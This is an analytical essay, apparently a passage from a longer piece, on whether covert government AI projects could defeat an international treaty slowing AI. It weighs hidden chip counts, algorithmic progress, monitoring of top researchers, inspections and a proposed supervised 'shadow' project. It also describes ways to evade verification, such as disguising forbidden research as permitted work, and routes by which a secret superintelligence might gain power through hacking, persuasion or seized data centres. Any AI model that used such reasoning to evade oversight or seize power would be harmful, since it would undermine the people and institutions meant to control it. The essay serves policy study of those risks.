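Publication is supposed to slow research, because a company gains less from an idea that its rivals can use immediately. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion said this effect is overstated, because a company still gains from being first. Another participant cited a podcast interviewer's suggestion that openness may attract researchers, because they like to publish. Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, found that argument compelling and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

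Regulators may find that difficult. A sceptic in the same discussion imagines an Indian company describing a new training method too vaguely for anyone to reconstruct it. The American regulator, with 200 staff and many other complaints, takes weeks to raise the matter. By then European and American companies have copied the method, and world leaders do not want a crisis over a product that seems only slightly better. The sceptic doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If he is right, the calculation above gives the covert project about ten years, which is close to the figure the plan relies on but leaves little margin.

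One critic of *Plan A* expects a radically efficient algorithm, which would make the comparison with open research irrelevant. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a single H100 can do. One reader objects that 1.5 million H100-equivalents would then be enough to run more than a million minds as efficient as a person's, however many chips everyone else had. No one knows how to write such an algorithm. Astral Codex Ten accepts a milder version of this point, arguing that a deal between countries that do not trust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI.

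### Starting close to the goal

The table assumes that open research is one year away from superintelligence when the deal begins. If it were only three months away, each figure would fall by three-quarters, and the 13 years in the middle row would become about three. A deal's start date could therefore matter as much as a large change in the number of hidden chips.

The AI Futures team agrees. One member wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI systems had started to take over AI research. He thought the outlook was very good if the deal began a year before AI could do all the programming in that research, as in the scenario, and better still if earlier. But negotiators may not know which situation they are in, and a government might agree to a deal only after AI was capable enough to frighten it.

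*Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, explains why a late start would be so dangerous. It argues that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more compute. Limited compute could prevent this by restricting how many experiments can run at once, and so could training time, since each new generation of AI may take months to train. The paper finds plausible ways around both problems, partly because better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past.

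Both limits would constrain a covert project more than a leading company, so work expected to take months might still take it years. But if a state already had a copy of such a system when the deal began, it would not need to repeat the years of research that produced it. Overseers would then have to worry about old copies of models, which can fit on a few storage drives, as well as chips.

### Research that needs few chips

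Some research could continue with very few chips. MIRI cites an early study which found that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. A similar share used fewer than 10^22 operations in their experiments. The chip limits in the MIRI draft would therefore have interfered with only about a third of the innovations. A covert project with 10,000 chips, the bottom of MIRI's range, could run 625 experiments at once on 16 chips each.

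This finding and the earlier claim that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute could both be true, because the study counts innovations, while the 90% figure concerns how much capability they add. An idea may begin on 16 chips but bring most of its benefit only in very large models. Developers also need to test ideas at scale before relying on them, because many that work in small models fail in large ones.

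The MIRI draft is meant to expose those larger tests. For declared training runs above 10^22 operations, inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved methods, and a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research. This would stop a covert project from secretly testing its discoveries in declared data centres, but the project could still use its own chips. With 10,000 H100s, a test of 10^24 operations would take a little over two days, and one of 10^26 would take almost eight months. How much the rule slows a project therefore depends on how large the tests have to be, which the study does not establish.

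### Watching the researchers

Since limits on chips would leave so much research untouched, MIRI proposes watching people as well. Leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and MIRI's researcher suspects that only a few hundred of them are critical. He guesses that if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Overseers could probably keep track of 500 people. They might also place auditors inside companies that used to do AI research, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

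Even if this worked perfectly, algorithms would still improve at a third of the present rate. By the earlier calculation, a project with 500,000 chips that received all the advances could then make up a 200-fold shortfall in about 14 years. A government could also recruit beyond the top 500, since about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Replacing the best researchers with less experienced ones would slow the project, but nobody has measured by how much.

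AI systems may make the list of names less useful, because a covert project with a good enough model would need fewer of the experts whom overseers could watch. When the post appeared, its author thought humans were still doing most of the work, but he warned that verification would become harder once AI could do research on its own. Developers have since handed more of their research to AI.

Those AI researchers would need chips, however. If each one used ten H100s (an invented figure), a project with 500,000 H100s could run 50,000 AI researchers but would have no chips left for their experiments. If it set aside half its chips for experiments, it could run 25,000. Automation thus lets a project replace scarce people with compute, which makes finding its chips more important.

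### Whether a covert lead would be decisive

A government that finished a hidden AI project would still have to turn a better AI into power over others. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, supporters of two plans disagreed about how hard this would be.

One participant favors dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and destroying many of the existing chips. Kokotajlo's team worries that a covert project with 100,000 chips would then matter more than under *Plan A*. By 2040, the project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress. Under *Plan A*, the same project's systems would be far behind those developed openly.

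The participant replied that a secret superintelligence would probably need factories, robots and more computers before it could defeat anyone. In a world that had given these up, other countries would notice them being built and could attack. But under *Plan A*, a government with a secret AI might seize some of the huge existing data centres and robot industries. He also put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at more than 70%. That is one person's guess, though a ten-year project would give spies many opportunities to discover it.

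Which of them is right depends on how a superintelligence would gain power. If it needed a large industry, the world without chip factories would be safer. If it could do serious damage by hacking or persuasion alone, a government could benefit from it without building anything that satellites might detect.

Criminal groups would have more trouble than states running a hidden AI project. One reader asked MIRI what would stop a drug cartel from building a superintelligence while governments held back. A MIRI researcher called this a non-trivial problem, but expected that member governments would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people with the necessary skills would want to work for a cartel. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion, so the richest groups might find it easier to raise the money than to hire the staff.

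### How far to trust the models

The AI Futures estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that AI Futures gives its own scenario only a 3–15% chance of happening, and objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. The objection also applies to the covert-project model. If agencies shared information badly or inspections started late, the hidden share of compute might be well above 1.4%. At 5%, a covert project would have 10 million H100-equivalents, a tenth as much compute as open research. Even with the steepest slowdown in the table, it would complete a year's worth of open research in five years.

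Counting hidden chips also leaves out forbidden work at declared sites. According to one reader, the plan concedes in a footnote that a member might disguise some research as permitted activity. If a member misused 1% of the world's compute this way, it would have two million H100-equivalents for forbidden work, more than the model's median for hidden chips.

Many members of the AI Futures team had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and they say they remain quite uncertain. The 80% interval is therefore the team's judgment and is not calculated from a sample of real cases. The team has considered offering prizes for better research on such questions.

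MIRI discusses an experiment that could replace some of the guesswork. International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they think a cheat might have, and see how far it gets. This could show which row of the table is closest to the truth. But the project's researchers would have to advance towards the technology that the treaty forbids, and MIRI's researcher is undecided about whether the knowledge would be worth that risk. The authorities would also still have to guess how many chips a cheat might have.
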